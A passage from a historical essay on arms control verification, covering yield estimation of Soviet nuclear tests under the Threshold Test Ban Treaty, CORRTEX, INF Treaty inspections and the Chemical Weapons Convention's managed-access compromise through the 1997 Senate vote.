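A 150-kiloton explosion shows up on seismometers all over the world, so detection was not in dispute. To find out whether a test had broken the limit, analysts had to estimate its yield, which they did in two steps. They measured the height of the first waves to arrive, the P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound does, and averaged the readings of many stations into a magnitude. Then they converted the magnitude into a yield with a formula fitted to explosions whose yields they knew:

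$$M = A + B\log_{10} q + \text{bias correction}$$

Here *M* is the magnitude, *q* is the yield in kilotons, and *A* and *B* are constants derived from past tests. The US government kept its values of *A* and *B* secret. The last term allows for differences in how well the rock beneath each test site carries P waves.

The explosions of known yield had taken place in Nevada and at the French site in the Sahara. The upper mantle under both sites is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of a P wave. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, stable rock that absorbs little. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal from Kazakhstan than from Nevada, and an analyst who applies the Nevada formula without a correction will overestimate the yield of a Soviet test.

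Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, so omitting a correction of *b* units multiplies every yield estimate by the same factor, $10^{b/B}$. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues used a correction of 0.35 for the Soviet site. If *B* is 0.75, an illustrative value, omitting that correction nearly triples the estimated yield, so a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be about 440 kilotons.

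The United States had seen the effect on its own territory. In 1965 it conducted a test called LONGSHOT, with an announced yield of 80 kilotons, on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, where the rock also carries P waves well. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. A foreign government using that formula to monitor a 150-kiloton limit would have accused the United States of a violation, although the test was little more than half the permitted size.

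Seismologists could also estimate the correction without Soviet help. Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface, largely bypass the hot rock. When researchers compared the two kinds of wave, they found that the P waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker than those from the Soviet sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), which van der Vink directed for Congress.

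As a more direct remedy, the treaty required each side, on ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, so that analysts could fit a separate formula to each area. Because the Senate did not approve the treaty, the two sides exchanged no such data until June 1988. Senators who withheld consent because the yields were uncertain were therefore delaying the data meant to reduce that uncertainty.

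### Half a correction

In April 1976 the Air Force office that ran the US monitoring network began reporting Soviet tests significantly above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow strongly rejected the charge. In 1977 the office's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. With the illustrative figures above, a correction of half the proper size would make a legal 150-kiloton test appear to be about 260 kilotons.

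A margin of this kind makes sense for raising an alarm, because analysts can look again at anything suspicious. But from 1981 to 1990 the executive branch used the estimates as evidence of guilt, repeatedly accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed the accusations to a failure to account properly for the differences between the test sites.

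*Lies that stopped a test ban*, a 1988 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, goes further and claims that the accusations were known to be false when first made. Its best argument is that seismologists had published proper procedures for estimating Soviet yields several years before the treaty. But the early charges may have been sincere, because an official who received the panel's cautious estimates could have believed the charges. This excuse became weaker as the reviews accumulated.

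### What a factor of two implies

Even a correct formula would have left random error, which US analysts described as a factor of two. For a test with a true yield of 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and about half between 118 and 190.

In early 1987 Robert Barker, the Pentagon official who led the US side in negotiations on testing, told senators that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability", an actual yield as high as 300. The 95 percent is the probability that the yield lies somewhere in a range whose upper end is 300, with only 2.5 percent left for values beyond each end. But a listener could easily conclude that the Soviets were almost certain to get away with tests of twice the legal size. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 300-kiloton test has about one chance in 40 of being measured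 at 150 or less. The chance of this happening with two such tests is one in 1,600, and with three it is one in 64,000. Each test is equally likely to be measured at 600 or more.

The one-in-40 figure is slightly too favourable to the monitors. Half of legal tests at the limit will read above 150 kilotons, so no government could make an accusation over a reading of 151. The Office compared a reading of 160 to driving at 58.7 miles per hour where the limit is 55, and suggested that only a reading of about 180 to 190 would justify concluding that a violation had probably occurred. If Washington made an accusation only when a test read above 190, and the spread of errors were the same, the chances for a single test would be as follows.

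| Uncertainty factor | Legal 150-kiloton test reads above 190 | 200-kiloton test reads below 190 | 300-kiloton test reads below 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 25% | 44% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 13% | 40% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 4% | 35% | under 0.1% |

Better measurement helps a great deal in protecting an innocent state and catching a gross violation. It helps much less in catching a test of 200 kilotons, which has a fair chance of passing even at the best accuracy. But such a test exceeds the legal limit by only a third, and repeating it would be risky, because the chance of five such tests all passing is only about 2 per cent, even with a factor-of-two uncertainty.

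The first column shows why nobody should judge a state by its highest readings. The Office calculated that if the Soviets exploded 20 devices of exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92 per cent chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more.

Seismologists could also reduce the random error by using several kinds of wave. If *Z* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, combining them gives

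$$F = e^{\ln K/\sqrt{Z}} = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

The errors are roughly symmetrical in the logarithm of the yield, and averaging *Z* independent errors of equal size divides their spread by the square root of *Z*. Two independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of two, therefore give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give about 1.5. Besides P waves and Rayleigh waves, analysts could use Lg waves, which are trapped in the Earth's crust and travel far across continents. At the Nevada site, US researchers got factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 from three separate methods, and 1.33 by combining them with suitable weights. The government had not formally adopted the combined method, so officials kept telling policymakers that the uncertainty was a factor of two.

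The formula applies only to random error. A wrong bias correction shifts every P-wave estimate in the same direction, and averaging more tests does not remove the error, so it matters more than random error in a dispute about compliance. If the correction is too large, the monitors underestimate yields, and a country that knows this can exploit the error to cheat. The American correction was too small, which made legal tests look illegal.

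The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered measurements with a factor-of-two uncertainty adequate. They reasoned that US monitors would detect a sustained programme above the limit, and that the Soviets would gain little from a single test that was measured inaccurately. Harold Brown later made much the same argument for SALT II. In 1974 the factor of two covered 90 per cent of estimates instead of 95, so by the later convention it was about 2.5. By the 1980s the measurements had improved, but the Reagan administration called them inadequate.

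### The evidence of compliance

The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have estimated yields above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about the same number came out above the limit. All the Soviet estimates were within the range expected from tests of 150 kilotons or less. For the six largest tests at the Kazakhstan site between 1976 and 1986, Sykes and his colleagues estimated an average yield of 153 kilotons from P waves alone, and 150 when they added surface waves where they had them. Adding surface waves lowered the largest single estimate from 176 to 161.

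The Livermore laboratory reached the same conclusion. Milo Nordyke, who ran its treaty verification programme, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 1987 that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. His testimony is stronger evidence than the same statement from a supporter of a ban, because Livermore was a weapons laboratory with an interest in continued testing. It also complicates van der Vink and Paine's claim that the debate went wrong because the institutions judging whether the treaties could be verified opposed further limits, since at least one of those institutions gave Congress an honest technical answer.

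The administration nevertheless repeated its charge in June 1988, when William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the evidence for a "likely violation" had grown stronger. When members asked for his reasoning, he said that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and that the United States could not yet do so. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating," he said. Burns was treating a lack of proof that the Soviets were complying as evidence that they were not. Krass had shown that nobody could provide such proof.

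At the same hearing, administration witnesses called the Office's study "flawed" and warned against using it to challenge the negotiations then under way. They offered no technical arguments, and the administration supplied none when the committee asked for them in writing. The chairman then added a foreword to the published transcript, which van der Vink and Paine call unprecedented, and in it he complained of "unsupportable and unsubstantiated charges". In February 1990 the Bush administration's first report on Soviet compliance dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit.

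### The best case for the administration

The most careful argument for the charge avoided the bias correction by comparing Soviet tests with each other. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) pointed out that waves from different tests in the same area pass through the same rock, so analysts can compare the tests without knowing the true yield of any of them. After 1978, the largest tests at the Kazakhstan site were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. Either the later tests were well over the limit, or the Soviets had spent more than two years testing at less than half of what the treaty allowed. The paper argued that the second possibility was hard to believe of a government that stretched every agreement as far as it could, especially when it was deploying a new generation of large missile warheads.

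The increase was real, as the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged, but the conclusion depended on an assumption about Soviet behaviour. A similar pattern had appeared in Kazakhstan in the two years before the limit took effect, and the Soviets might have moved their larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. The Office thought it telling that Moscow had offered to let Americans measure tests directly at the site. Such measurements would correct estimates of past tests as well as future ones, so they would expose any earlier cheating. This argument was not available in 1984, because the Soviets had rejected the American proposal for direct measurement and did not offer to calibrate the test sites until July 1987. The suspicion was therefore easier to defend when the Heritage Foundation published it than when Burns repeated it four years later.

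Judgments about compliance must depend partly on expectations about the other side. The technical report *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* says a decision-maker may weigh potential Soviet violation scenarios and their significance, as well as the uncertainty of the data. An official who thought Soviet cheating very likely could reasonably give a high reading more weight than one who did not, but neither could call the reading itself proof.

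The critics were also right that the treaty's exchange of data had no safeguard against lying. The Heritage Foundation feared that the Soviets would supply false yields for the two reference tests and so make all their other tests look smaller. Many experts agreed that the data would be of doubtful value unless someone could check them. Barker also gave a reason to care about violations that earlier administrations had dismissed. He said most Soviet intercontinental missiles now carried warheads of about 500 kilotons, much smaller than those deployed in 1974, so a test at 300 to 450 kilotons would reveal much more about whether they worked. But laboratories had become better at predicting a warhead's full yield from a smaller test, which reduced the value of cheating.

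The same Heritage paper also said that ratification would harm US security even if Moscow accepted effective verification procedures. It called for the United States to develop and test warheads above 150 kilotons to destroy hardened Soviet targets. The paper's verification objection was a pretext in the sense used here, even though some of its technical points were sound. The administration is harder to classify, because it made a specific demand and eventually got most of what it asked for.

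### A cable beside the bomb

The demand was for a technique called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, drilled about ten metres from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave moves through the rock and crushes the cable, shortening it from the bottom up. Instruments on the surface record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock.

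The administration announced in August 1986 that CORRTEX would measure Soviet tests above 50 kilotons to within a factor of 1.3 if they took place in rock of a kind familiar from US testing. Officials often left out this condition in public. They also described CORRTEX as a "direct" measurement, although it infers the yield from the motion of the surrounding rock, as seismology does. The claimed accuracy rested on four experiments in Nevada, and many things could go wrong in using the method elsewhere. According to van der Vink and Paine, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device would change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. For one American test in granite, with a known yield of 62 kilotons, the average estimate was 60 kilotons if analysts used the right few thousandths of a second of data and 110 if they used a slightly longer interval.

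The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet site had been calibrated, and suggested using CORRTEX for the calibration. One or two CORRTEX measurements would determine the bias correction, and seismometers could measure every later test without a foreign team at the site. The administration wanted to use CORRTEX at every test above 50 kilotons.

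The difference mattered because CORRTEX can measure only a test that the host has announced and allowed foreigners to prepare for. It can't detect a secret explosion, so it would be useless for monitoring a complete ban, whereas work on seismology would help monitor both a threshold and a complete ban. In a September 1988 *Defense News* article opposing a test ban, Frank Gaffney, who had recently left his post as a deputy assistant secretary of defence, wrote that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban regarded the "inherent limitations of CORRTEX" as virtues. The more time the governments spent on techniques that had no use once testing stopped, the easier it would be to resist a ban. White House officials told *Scientific American* privately that they hoped to draw attention away from supporters of a test ban by appearing to make progress.

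Gaffney was on the same side as the people whose reasoning he described, so he had no obvious motive to discredit them. His account does not prove that every official who supported CORRTEX thought this way. Officials who believed the accusations had reason to want better measurements of large Soviet tests, and the technique required Moscow to admit American teams to its test site.

Each side tried the technique on the other's territory in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada to see CORRTEX measure an American test. The *Washington Post* reported that the two cables gave yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both above the treaty limit of 150. The State Department said that the test had complied with the limit, and the US negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said that its yield was clearly below 150. The Soviet news agency TASS noted that Soviet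 seismic instruments, which the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, gave 140 kilotons.

If the reported numbers were right, CORRTEX was as accurate as claimed, since a reading of 163 kilotons is well within a factor of 1.3 of the 150-kiloton limit. The Americans were entitled to the ordinary allowance for measurement error that they were asking for, but their own government was refusing it to Soviet tests with readings not much higher.

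### Stations on Soviet soil

Seismometers inside the Soviet Union would have improved the estimates, especially for tests below 50 kilotons, by recording Lg and surface waves that fade before they reach distant stations. In 1979, during Carter's negotiations for a complete ban, the US delegation proposed a station in the Russian city of Obninsk, which the two governments could set up without waiting for the rest of the monitoring network. The Soviets accepted a few months later. By then they had intervened in Afghanistan, and Washington had tightened its controls on exporting technology. It decided that it could not supply the equipment and withdrew the proposal. The invasion is enough to explain the withdrawal without a hidden motive, but the decision left the United States without data that it later complained of lacking.

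Private scientists began monitoring near the Soviet test site before the US government did. In May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to install three temporary seismic stations around the site, in Kazakhstan. As part of the arrangement, the Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size nearby so that the scientists could calibrate their instruments. One station clearly recorded an explosion of only 0.01 kilotons (ten tons) from 255 kilometres away.

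In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations of its own. The Soviets appeared willing to accept them, but the White House rejected the idea. That year Barker told the Senate that the seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet tests, only extrapolations from tests far from the Soviet Union. In June 1988 the administration told the House committee that comparing Soviet stations with CORRTEX "would serve no practical purpose", and that there was too little data to support the accuracy the seismologists claimed.

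This is the strongest evidence of bad faith in the case, and it does not depend on Gaffney. An official who sincerely believed that seismology was unreliable for lack of data should have wanted the stations, which would either have provided the data or proved him right. He might still have preferred CORRTEX for measuring yields and feared that accepting the stations would weaken the American negotiating position. But neither reason explains why he would object to collecting both kinds of measurement and comparing them.

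The United States also withheld some of the data it did receive. It had the yields of the Soviet half of the 1988 experiment and of five earlier Soviet tests. A lawyers' group and the NRDC sued for their release, and an NRDC witness testified that a Soviet deputy foreign minister had said Moscow was willing to publish the experiment's yield. The US negotiator declared that the two sides had never agreed to release it. The court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

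Meanwhile, Soviet scientists published the yields of many past explosions in a technical journal. A seismic array in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of these explosions, and van der Vink and Paine found that the yields estimated from these waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones. The sample was small and the Soviets had supplied the published yields, but the signals were weak and recorded far from the site, so closer stations could be expected to do better. By 1993 a joint programme of the US university consortium, the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy was installing a network of about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union.

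### A treaty that came into force too late to use

The Soviets also changed course. They had stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to join them, but resumed after 19 months without an American response. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow then tried not to offend Washington over testing, because it wanted agreements on strategic missiles and conventional forces. It accepted detailed new rules for monitoring large tests, including on-site measurement. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), the success of the joint experiments led to ratification.

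On 25 September 1990 the Senate approved both treaties unanimously. The verification objection to the threshold treaty was, on the record, decisive, since the administrations supported ratification once Moscow met it. The same objection had also helped to delay a complete test ban for most of a decade, but it was not the only obstacle to one. Besides better verification, the Reagan administration's conditions for a complete ban included deep arms reductions, a better balance of conventional forces, and a time when the United States no longer depended on nuclear deterrence, none of which seismic stations or cables could provide. The Bush administration told senators that it would have to implement the two treaties for an unspecified period before it could consider any further limits on testing.

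The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Americans had delayed it to obtain new on-site measurements of Soviet tests, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so they never used those measurements on a Soviet test under the treaty.

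## When the demand for inspections was accepted: missiles and chemical weapons, 1984–1997

By the time the Soviet Union let American teams measure its nuclear tests, it had accepted far more intrusive inspections of its missile forces. American officials had asked for such inspections for years, and some of them seem to have counted on a refusal. When Moscow agreed, the US government had to decide how many foreign inspectors it would admit to its own bases, laboratories and factories.

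### An invitation to look anywhere

In April 1984 Vice President George Bush presented a draft treaty banning chemical weapons to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already forbade the use of such weapons in war, but countries could still make and store them. Verification was difficult because chemical weapons look much like ordinary ones and many of their ingredients are also used in fertilisers and pesticides. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Bush offered "an entirely new concept" for verification. Every country would open its military sites, and any other site its government owned or controlled, to international inspectors at short notice, with no right of refusal.

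Officials called this inspection "anywhere, anytime", but the offer excluded purely private property. The Soviet state owned all of the country's chemical plants, while private companies owned most American ones, so the rule would have opened the whole Soviet industry to inspection but only part of the American one.

Reagan had approved the proposal two weeks earlier in a secret directive, *US Initiative to Ban Chemical Weapons*. He said the proposal was meant to deter violations by making inspectors more likely to expose them. He also ordered a study of how to protect sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons, and told officials to keep modernising the American chemical arsenal until a treaty removed the threat.

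Moscow turned the idea down. A Soviet account of the talks, now on the Marxists Internet Archive, calls the draft an old ploy with extra precautions to rule out progress. In July, according to The Press' *Soviets dash U.S. chemical ban hopes* (1984), the US negotiator complained that the Soviets had rejected his verification proposals without offering any of their own. Two years later the talks were still stuck on short-notice inspections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stall on Chemical Arms, U.S. Aides Say*.

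### Moscow agrees

The talks on intermediate-range missiles had run into the same difficulty. They covered land-based missiles with ranges of roughly 500 to 5,500 km, above all the Soviet SS-20, a truck-mounted missile with three warheads. In 1981 Reagan had proposed the "zero option": the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The Soviets refused, and the American missiles began to arrive in 1983.

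Soviet policy on inspection changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1986, at a European security conference in Stockholm, his government agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on Soviet soil, with no right to refuse them. At the Reykjavik summit in October, Gorbachev accepted in principle that inspectors would watch the destruction of missiles and check those that remained. In February 1987, his adviser Alexander Yakovlev advised him that Moscow needed major initiatives to get any agreement before Reagan left office, and that the concessions would not harm Soviet security (National Security Archive, 2019).

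On 12 March 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections, both of sites that each side had declared and of others where either side suspected hidden missiles. Inspectors would also be stationed permanently at certain factories. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting this "any time and place" proposal, and in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz more than Washington was ready for.

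An official US history of the talks, which the CIA later released, gives a more complicated account. The Soviet draft treaty of 27 April included most of the American measures but omitted inspections of suspect sites. In other respects it went further, since it would have allowed inspections of American bases in third countries and of private factories working for the government. The Soviets then claimed publicly that their plan was more demanding, while their negotiators in Geneva had trouble explaining parts of it. Neither side's account is neutral, because Moscow wanted credit for openness and American officials wanted credit for extracting it. In both accounts, though, the Soviets had given up their general refusal of inspections. That spring, *Time* called Gorbachev "the man who keeps saying yes".

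### Washington narrows its demand

American officials now had to consider Soviet inspectors in the United States. In August 1987 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported that the United States was studying visits at two hours' notice and the stationing of six teams of 100 inspectors in each country. It added that some Senate Democrats were reportedly considering blocking the treaty, partly because they thought the inspections were too intrusive.

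That month the administration dropped its plan for resident inspectors at missile factories and cut the number of surprise visits. Its spokesmen said that Gorbachev had just agreed to give up all the missiles in question, whereas the earlier plan would have left each side with 100 warheads, and that a total ban was easier to check. Other officials told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*) that the change removed provisions Moscow could have used for spying. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said the Soviets must not use verification to acquire American technology unconnected with the treaty. The European countries where the American missiles stood had also raised questions about inspections on their territory.

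The official explanation had a sound technical basis. If each side could keep 33 SS-20s or their equivalent, an inspector who found one would have to work out whether it was legal, and each side would need crews and test flights to maintain the permitted force. Under a total ban, any missile, crew or test flight would be a violation. US negotiators had made this argument in April, before Gorbachev accepted the ban, so they did not invent it to cover a retreat. But although a ban makes a hidden missile less useful to its owner, it does not make the missile easier to find.

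According to the CIA's history, once the Soviets had agreed to the ban, officials weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspections against Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" in the United States, and decided to accept inspections "short of 'anywhere, anytime'". Inspecting private property raised a constitutional question as well as a commercial one, because the Fourth Amendment protects Americans against unreasonable searches and a treaty does not override it.

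Moscow soon revived the plan for factory inspectors. In October the Soviets disclosed that an inspector could not easily tell the first stage of the SS-20 by eye from that of the SS-25, a longer-range missile that they could go on building. So they offered the Americans a permanent post at the plant in Votkinsk, west of the Urals, where workers had assembled both missiles. In exchange the Soviets got a post at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made parts of an American missile.

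### What the INF Treaty's inspectors did

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors then checked the list and tracked what happened to the items on it. The table draws on the CIA's history and on the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Agency to Check Treaty Compliance*.

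| Inspection | Purpose | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | Within 90 days of the treaty taking effect |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Over three years |
| Short notice | Make sure that no missiles had returned to declared sites | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five, then 10 for five |
| Factory gate | Make sure that no banned missiles left the plant | 30 inspectors living at each of two plants |

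The short-notice quotas allowed each country 185 visits over 13 years. Inspectors could look inside any structure or container big enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher. At the factory gates, they could image every missile canister that came out and open the end of eight canisters a year to measure the stage inside. Up to six times a year, the United States could tell the Soviets to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring out the missiles, so that satellite images would show they were not SS-20s.

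The Pentagon set up a 40-person agency to conduct and host these inspections, and more than 230 took place in the first year, according to the encyclopedia entry *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. By the National Security Archive's figures, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Inspectors had no right to visit a site that was not on the lists. In a speech defending the treaty, held in the CIA file on its monitoring, Nitze said that only inspections anytime and anywhere, without refusal, would have done more to rule out a hidden missile. Critics took up this point, and in 1988 Richard Perle, who had recently left his post as assistant secretary of defence, warned that the Soviets might hide SS-20s and fire them from equipment built for the SS-25. The Los Angeles Times' *Perle Backs Non-Nuclear Cruise Missiles* reported that General Larry Welch, the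 Air Force chief of staff, replied, much as Nitze had, that the treaty banned the test flights such a force would need. The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

Both sides feared spying and acted on that fear. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* repeats a defector's story that Soviet visitors to American aircraft plants wore shoes with adhesive soles, which picked up metal filings that revealed the alloys. A US official said that when foreign inspectors went to the Soviet chemical depot at Shikhany, their hosts had repainted the walls, repaved the roads and brushed the ground to keep anyone from taking samples. If this is accurate, the Soviets had agreed to be inspected but still limited what the inspectors could learn.

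### Chemical weapons and managed access

In August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Conference on Disarmament that his country would accept mandatory challenge inspections of suspected chemical sites, with no right of refusal. Bush had put forward this principle in 1984, but a month before Shevardnadze's speech, Reagan's staff had privately advised the president that it was not good enough.

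Their paper prepared Reagan for a visit from the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, who was likely to press for a chemical treaty. It is in the Reagan Library's *Important History Pre-1987 [Material Left for Fritz Ermarth] (4)*. The staff wrote that, in the intelligence agencies' estimate, the draft treaty "remains essentially unverifiable", even with inspections anywhere and anytime. They added that the Soviets could keep up a secret programme and stockpile, or quickly convert ordinary chemical plants to weapons production without detection. The staff reminded Reagan that he and all his agencies had known of the "great difficulties" in January 1984, before Bush went to Geneva.

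Britain had proposed a milder system, in which a country that did not want to admit inspectors could offer other evidence and would have ten days to satisfy its accuser. Reagan's staff objected that this fell short of American standards, but noted in the same paragraph that those standards did not provide effective verification either. They also gave a reason for delay unrelated to inspections. The United States had begun a programme to build binary weapons, which hold two less dangerous chemicals that mix to form a nerve agent on the way to the target. Congress was reluctant and production was slow, so a treaty that took effect before the early to mid-1990s would leave the country with few or no binary weapons. The staff wrote that "we need time" to produce them before any ban on production.

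Someone could sincerely doubt that a chemical weapons ban could be policed and still want to build the weapons first. But the paper shows that, at that date, the United States would not have agreed to a ban even if the Soviets had accepted its terms. The United States publicly demanded inspections anywhere and anytime, while privately holding that these would not be enough.

The need for time had passed by 1990, when Bush, now president, agreed with Gorbachev that both countries would stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Critics complained that the United States still had no specific position on how challenge inspections would work, six years after proposing them. In the summer of 1991 it finally set out a position, which called for weaker inspections than it had first proposed. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted Elisa Harris of the Brookings Institution, a Washington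 research centre, as saying that the same man who had demanded inspections that could not be refused was now arguing against intrusive ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, adopted a compromise called managed access. A member may demand a challenge inspection of any site, public or private. The Executive Council, a body of member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The suspected country cannot refuse, but it may wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them through the site's perimeter. Inside, it may cover equipment, remove papers, shut down computers and limit the inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. If it withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the site complies with the treaty.

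Managed access protects military and commercial secrets fairly well. It is less good at detecting a small stock of weapons, which the host may be able to move in four days. A production line is harder to remove, and nerve agents leave traces. There is little evidence of how managed access works when a member is suspected of cheating, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

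### Whether the demands were meant to be refused

Several people who knew the Reagan administration say that the demands were meant to fail. A member of the US missile delegation, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), recalled that substantial elements in the administration wanted no agreement, so they argued for "deliberately unrealistic" inspections. A former colleague of Perle's told the Los Angeles Times (*Perle Wages Behind-the-Scenes Crusade Against Kremlin*) that Perle made demands so radical that the Soviets had no chance of accepting them.

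The zero option came from the same source. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST), a US diplomat says that people saw it as an attempt to sabotage the talks. In *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, the historian Lawrence Wittner reports Perle's recollection that Weinberger resisted the idea because he wanted the American missiles in Europe and "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". The dispute concerned missiles, not inspections, and other officials denied that the option was designed to be rejected. But Perle's account shows that at least one senior official judged an arms proposal partly by the risk that the other side would agree.

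People's actions after Moscow agreed are better evidence than their later recollections. In November 1987, with the missile treaty nearly finished, a White House aide thought Perle might be "stepping away from his support" of it, according to papers in the Reagan Library. The aide also suspected that Perle was mainly trying to rescue the nomination of Frank Gaffney, the official who later described the use of CORRTEX to cause delay. Gaffney resigned that week, citing substantive disagreements, but Reagan still signed the treaty.

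The reply to the charge of insincerity is that governments learn what inspections will require of them only when they are about to accept them. Until 1986 nobody in Washington had to decide which laboratories Soviet officers might enter, because no Soviet officers were coming. Britain, Australia and Japan, which nobody had accused of trying to wreck the talks, also changed their minds. They backed the weaker American proposal on chemical inspections in 1991 despite earlier misgivings about relaxing the rules. But France and Canada led the opposition to the proposal, although inspectors would have come to their sites as well.

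This reply explains the retreat better than it explains the original demand. Reagan's 1984 directive had ordered a study of the risk to sensitive sites, so officials already knew that inspections would carry risks. A government that expected Moscow to accept would have had good reason to assess those risks, but Washington was slow to do so. It is unlikely that the whole administration was bluffing. The demand suited both officials who wanted a strong treaty and officials who wanted none, and as long as Moscow refused, they did not have to find out that they disagreed.

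### The Senate in 1997

President Clinton submitted the chemical treaty to the US Senate for approval in 1993, and the Senate was due to vote in September 1996. The administration called off the vote after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, questioned whether the treaty was verifiable and whether it would cover the countries that mattered most.

The objection was technically stronger against the Chemical Weapons Convention than it had been against the threshold test ban. Nobody had doubted that a 150-kiloton test could be detected, but a few tons of nerve agent can be hidden in a warehouse. James Woolsey, Clinton's first director of central intelligence, told senators in 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations, especially small ones. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* argued that inspectors could not catch violators who were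 serious about hiding. Three former defence secretaries, including Weinberger, testified against the treaty in April 1997. Senators Jesse Helms and Jon Kyl led the opposition in the Senate, and Gaffney campaigned outside it.

Some of these critics wanted things that inspection could not supply. One paper urged the Senate to demand a new treaty that would let the United States keep a chemical stockpile as a deterrent. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* treats Bush's decision to drop "any time, anywhere" inspections as a unilateral concession, although by the reasoning of Heritage's other paper, such inspections could not have caught a determined violator either. Opponents also warned that inspectors would steal trade secrets and search American businesses without warrants. Stronger inspections would have given that complaint more force, so no single change could have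 answered both it and the complaint that inspections were too weak.

Clinton's officials and the treaty's supporters spent months negotiating the 28 agreed conditions with Helms and the Republican leader, Trent Lott. Besides the limits on challenge inspections and on taking samples abroad that Chayes describes, one condition required a search warrant wherever an owner refused to admit inspectors. Others required regular reports to the Senate on other countries' compliance and capped the American contribution to costs. The conditions did more to protect Americans from inspection than to help catch violators in other countries. Clinton also agreed to move the arms control agency into the State Department, as Helms wanted, and promised Lott in writing that he would withdraw from the treaty if other countries used it to spread dangerous technology.

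Five further conditions were disputed, and the treaty's supporters expected any one of them to keep the United States out. One would have delayed ratification until the president could certify that US intelligence was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations. Woolsey's testimony suggests that no president could honestly have certified this. The Senate struck out all five conditions and approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans, including Lott, voted for it.

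For some Republicans, then, concessions could meet the verification objection, even though the concessions had little to do with detection. Dole endorsed the treaty the day before the vote and cited the new conditions. The senators who voted no had mostly asked for certainty about Russia, Iraq or other governments, which no American concession could provide.

The objection failed mainly because the United States was already giving up its chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the old stockpile, and the binary programme had ended. The treaty's defenders could point to this, and could add that American intelligence agencies would have to watch foreign programmes with or without inspectors. Colin Powell and other retired commanders supported the treaty. So did the main association of chemical manufacturers, whose members faced trade restrictions if the United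 States stayed out. In the test-ban disputes, by contrast, the weapons laboratories stood to lose their tests.

The treaty was also harder to present as a Democratic mistake because Reagan had proposed it and Bush had signed it. The Senate faced a deadline as well, since the convention would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States, and countries outside it would have no seat on its Executive Council and no inspectors of their own. Lott allowed the bargaining and the vote under these pressures. In 1999, the Republicans who had lost made sure that the test ban treaty would not reach the floor on similar terms.

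## The Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999

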